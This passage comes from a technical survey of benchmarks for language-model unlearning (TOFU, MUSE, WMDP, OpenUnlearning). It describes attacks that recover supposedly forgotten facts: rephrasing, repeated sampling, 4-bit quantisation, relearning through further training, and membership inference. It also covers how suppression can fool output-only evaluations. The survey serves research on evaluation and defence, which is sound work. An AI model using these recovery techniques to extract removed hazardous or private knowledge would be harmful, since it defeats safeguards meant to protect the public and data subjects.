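The table shows some results for the news articles. The last column is the knowledge score on retained articles, where higher is better.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Retained knowledge |
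|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent on F | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent on F, with training on R | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Preference-based unlearning, with a penalty for drifting on R | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten articles but still scores 20.8 and 33.1, because ROUGE also counts matching words unrelated to the forgotten fact. Successful unlearning should therefore not produce a score of zero. Gradient ascent reaches zero by destroying the model, as the last column shows, but MUSE counts any memorisation score below the retrained model's as a success.

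The leakage score penalises overshooting. In MUSE's convention, an AUC near 0 means the model fits forgotten articles better than unseen ones, and an AUC near 1 means it fits them worse. The retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so a leakage of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, at which an attacker can pick out nearly all the forgotten articles.

This score is the closest of the benchmark scores to a security game, but it uses a single attack that applies the same rule to every text. It also subtracts the retrained model's score on only one split of the data, so it can miss leaks that the swap test of Tu and colleagues would find.

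### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers apply an unlearning method to an existing model and hope its accuracy falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the benchmark this way, with scientific papers and other documents on the hazardous topics as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. It checks the model's remaining abilities with MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

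Nobody can list all the pretraining texts from which the model learned these subjects, so there is no retrained model to compare it with. Accuracy near 25% is a poor substitute. A model that always picks option A scores about 25% even if it knows every answer. A model that had never read anything hazardous but knew ordinary biology could rule out some wrong options and might score 40%. Lowering its score to 25% would mean removing ordinary biology too.

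The attacker in this test is also very weak. It asks each question once, in a fixed format, and accepts the model's first choice.

### OpenUnlearning and scores that retraining loses

OpenUnlearning is a software package that runs all three benchmarks with nine unlearning methods and 16 metrics. Dorna and colleagues also used it to test the metrics themselves. They trained 30 small models on the TOFU facts to be forgotten, presented in various formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good metric should separate the two groups. They then checked whether each metric's result for about 400 unlearned models still held after they rounded the models' parameters to 4 bits, and after they trained the models further on the forgotten data.

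| Metric | Separates the two groups (AUC) | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest. It did best overall. The first column may overstate how well all the metrics work, since a model that never saw the facts is easier to tell from one that learned them than from one that has partly unlearned them.

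The relearning test includes the right control. Its score is

(rise in the retrained model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score), capped at 1.

If the retrained model gains 0.2 from training on F and the unlearned model gains 0.5, the result is 0.4. The low values in the table suggest that unlearned models often learn the forgotten facts faster than models that were never trained on them. But because the result is capped at 1, random variation alone would push an average somewhat below 1. The rounding test has no retrained model as a control and compares each unlearned model only with itself.

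Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight methods on TOFU by a composite score for forgetting, privacy and utility. The retrained model scored 0.58, and the best method, the preference-based SimNPO, scored 0.53. The retrained model scored only 0.31 on forgetting alone, while a form of gradient ascent scored 0.97 because it forgot far more than retraining would. The privacy component penalized that method heavily. Other ways of combining the scores gave very different rankings.

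Some recent papers use composite scores that don't penalize over-forgetting. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) combines utility with two measures of how badly the model does on forgotten questions. On the smallest TOFU split, the retrained model scores 0.655 and the paper's method scores at least 0.80. A model with the same utility as the retrained model would score about 0.82 if it gave the forgotten answers zero probability and shared no words with them. This may satisfy a developer who wants to suppress the answers, but the score rewards forgetting more than a retrained model would, so a higher score can mean less resemblance to one.

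### Rephrased questions

A model may fail a benchmark's questions but still answer them when they are asked in a different form. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested this with facts about 200 famous people, assuming an attacker who has only black-box access and asks simple questions. Training a model to refuse questions about these people reduced the probability it assigned to the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent, which trains on ordinary text, reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice ones.

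The famous people appear throughout the pretraining data, so this comparison has no model that never learned about them. Such a model would still assign about 25% probability to the right letter on a four-option question. That makes it hard to say how large a reduction to expect, but a 5% reduction is small.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, July 2026) does include a retrained control. Yang and Yeung taught small models invented facts, applied unlearning to remove those facts, and compared the results with models trained without them. Some unlearned models closely matched the retrained one on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that never learned them, a factor of about 17 in probability. Even a comparison with a retrained model can therefore miss retained knowledge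 if the evaluator reuses the wording that the unlearning method trained on.

### Repeated sampling

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next word. Real users usually get randomly sampled answers and can ask again. *Leak@k* (2025) compared the two methods on 400 forgotten TOFU questions. With greedy decoding, 81% of the questions had a leakage score of 0 and so looked safe. With sampling, their average score rose to 0.107. The average over all 400 hardly changed, because the questions that had leaked with greedy decoding leaked less consistently with sampling.

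If every "safe" question leaked in 10.7% of samples, an attacker who drew 20 samples would see at least one leak 90% of the time. The real leaks are probably concentrated in fewer questions. The attacker would also need a way to recognise the right answer among the 20.

This comparison queries the same unlearned model in two ways, so it doesn't separate memory from lucky guesses. A retrained model would also sometimes output "historical fiction" when prompted for Carmen Montenegro's genre, and drawing 20 samples from it as well would show how often.

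### Quantisation

Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer bits to save memory. Researchers first reported in 2024 that this can bring back forgotten answers. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that, on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to 4 bits.

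*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains why 4-bit rounding can undo unlearning. If the largest parameter is 1, the rounding step is 1/8 with 4 bits and 1/128 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.30 to 0.31, both values round to 0.25 with 4 bits, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 0.297 and 0.313, so the change remains. When most changes are this small, 4-bit rounding turns the unlearned model back into a rounded copy of the original.

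Rounding adds no data, so the model can't be relearning the facts. Rounding could still shift scores for other reasons, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also rounded the retrained model. On the news articles, the retrained model's verbatim score fell by 0.2 points and its knowledge score rose by 2.8. On the books, both scores fell. Rounding alone therefore doesn't produce a jump close in size to the one from 13% to 54%.

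The jump after rounding is more informative than the 54%. In Lee and colleagues' results, the retrained model reaches 52% of the original's knowledge score and 36% of its verbatim score without having been trained on the articles. The unlearned models therefore scored well below the retrained level at full precision, and near or above it after rounding. The experiment shows that small changes to the parameters had been hiding the answers.

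Some methods withstand the test. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by altering the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful in general.

### Further training

Further training can also bring forgotten answers back. Training on F would teach any model the facts, so *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used only data that doesn't directly answer the test questions. Even so, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some evaluations add a lot of new information to the model and may be re-teaching answers rather than recovering them. The paper recommends adding as little information as possible during a test.

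*BLUR* (2025) tested models by training them further on texts of varying relevance to the forgotten subject. Scores on the forgotten questions rose in every case, even with barely related text, and rose more with more relevant text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the more relevant datasets had also been larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

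Filler text can't teach a model about Harry Potter, but the score in these experiments measures word overlap with the original model's answers, which may rise because a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again. Giving the same training to a model that was never trained on the books would show how much of the rise comes from this recovery.

A second experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues avoids most of the problem. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, trained it further on one of two sets of questions, and tested whether it could give the forgotten authors' full names. The first set contained other questions about the same authors. The second asked for full names, as the test did, but for different authors. In one setting with gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the names, while training on the second quickly restored them.

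The second set contained none of the forgotten names, and the test counted only exact matches. A model that had never seen "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" would have almost no chance of producing it, so the name must have survived unlearning. The paper's explanation is that unlearning mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") and not the names that follow. When the forget set was rephrased in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps.

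### Judging a model without a retrained reference

Developers can't afford to retrain the largest models even once. Yang and Yeung asked whether an evaluator can test unlearning without a retrained model. They used models small enough to retrain, up to 1.7 billion parameters, so that they could run each proposed test on the retrained model, which should pass any sound test.

The experiments covered 45 cases, from nine models with five random seeds each. In each case, the model learned four invented facts to forget and four to keep. Various unlearning methods then produced 820 candidates across all cases. The most successful test is a screen that uses 16 more invented facts, on which no model was trained. For each fact, the evaluator compares the candidate's loss on new phrasings with that of the base model, which had not learned any of the facts. If, relative to the base model, the candidate's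 loss is significantly lower on the facts it was meant to forget than on the unseen ones, the screen rejects the candidate.

On a final set of questions that the researchers had kept sealed, the screen rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. It also excluded 498 of the 820 candidates. An earlier version with only four unseen facts could not have excluded any candidate. There are only 70 ways to divide the ranks between four forgotten and four unseen facts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70 (0.014), while a fair test of 20 candidates at once requires 0.0025.

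Passing the screen is weak evidence of success, for the same reason that a high p-value on TOFU is. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% had a gap of at most 0.93 nats between forgotten and unseen facts, which is a typical difference between separate retraining runs.

Tests with fixed thresholds did much worse. One required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. In another, the candidate was taught the forgotten facts again and had to end up within 0.5 nats of the original model. The retrained model passed the first test in 11 of 45 cases, the second in 7, and the whole set of tests in one. The original model, which had learned the retained facts directly, passed the first test in four cases. The thresholds were the reason that only three of the 820 candidates met all the requirements.

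Yang and Yeung then set the thresholds from the retrained model's own scores, with an allowance for the variation between retraining runs. With these thresholds, they certified 38 candidates in 15 cases. Of those candidates, 29 came from the model family whose retraining runs varied most, and which therefore had the largest allowance. The method also needs several retrained models, which developers of large models don't have.

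An evaluator who looks only at outputs can also mistake suppression for unlearning. When the researchers only suppressed the answers the original model was supposed to forget, it passed the recalibrated output tests in 12 of 45 cases with its knowledge intact. They expect that further training would reveal the suppression, because the model would relearn the facts at once.

On TOFU, the screen rejected every candidate. TOFU's answers follow patterns, so a retrained model can partly guess them, with a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats. The loss was about 8 on new questions about facts no model had learned. No correctly unlearned model would reach 8 on TOFU's answers, so the loss on unseen facts is the wrong reference for this benchmark. Yang and Yeung prove, under fairly strong assumptions, that an evaluator without a retrained model can reliably choose a good candidate only if the retrained model's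 level of forgetting can be worked out from what the evaluator observes. This condition fails when the retained data lets a model infer the forgotten facts.

A developer of a large model could apply this by planting invented facts in the training data, keeping similar ones out, and using the screen to reject methods that fail to remove the planted facts. The screen could not certify the methods that pass. It would also reveal little about the kind of knowledge WMDP covers, because ordinary textbooks in the retained data partly imply that knowledge. The evidence so far comes from small models and four facts at a time.

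### The benchmarks compared

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to mid-2026 and finds no method for language models that achieves equivalence to retraining. It concludes that current benchmarks detect suppressed behaviour well but can't certify removal. None of the tests below lets the attacker compare the unlearned model with the original, so none would detect extraction attacks that require both.

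| Benchmark | Property tested | Nearest formal definition | Attacker's access | Snapshots held | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget quality | Truth ratios resemble those of one retrained model | Certified removal, but with no ε or δ | Probabilities of chosen answers | Unlearned model | That the remaining difference is small |
| MUSE, leakage score | One membership attack does about as well as on a retrained model | Unlearning sample inference game | Word probabilities | Unlearned model | That an attack with a separate rule for each text would fail |
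| MUSE, memorisation scores | Outputs share few words with forgotten texts and answers | Extraction-based definition, with a few fixed queries | Text outputs | Unlearned model | That the model resembles a retrained one, or would fail rephrased questions |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice accuracy is near chance | Extraction-based definition, with no reference model | One multiple-choice answer per question | Unlearned model | That the model lacks the knowledge |
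| OpenUnlearning, relearning test | Forgotten facts return no faster than in a retrained model | Extraction-based definition, with a budget for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on F | Unlearned model | That other training data or other attacks would fail |
| OpenUnlearning, rounding test | Scores on F don't rise at 4 bits | Extraction-based definition, with rounding as the only attack and no reference model | Parameters | Unlearned model | That the facts were absent before rounding |
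| Yang and Yeung's screen | Forgotten facts are no more familiar than unseen ones | Extraction-based definition, with unseen facts in place of a reference model | Probabilities of chosen answers | Unlearned model and the base model | That the model matches a retrained one, or that nobody has merely suppressed the answers |
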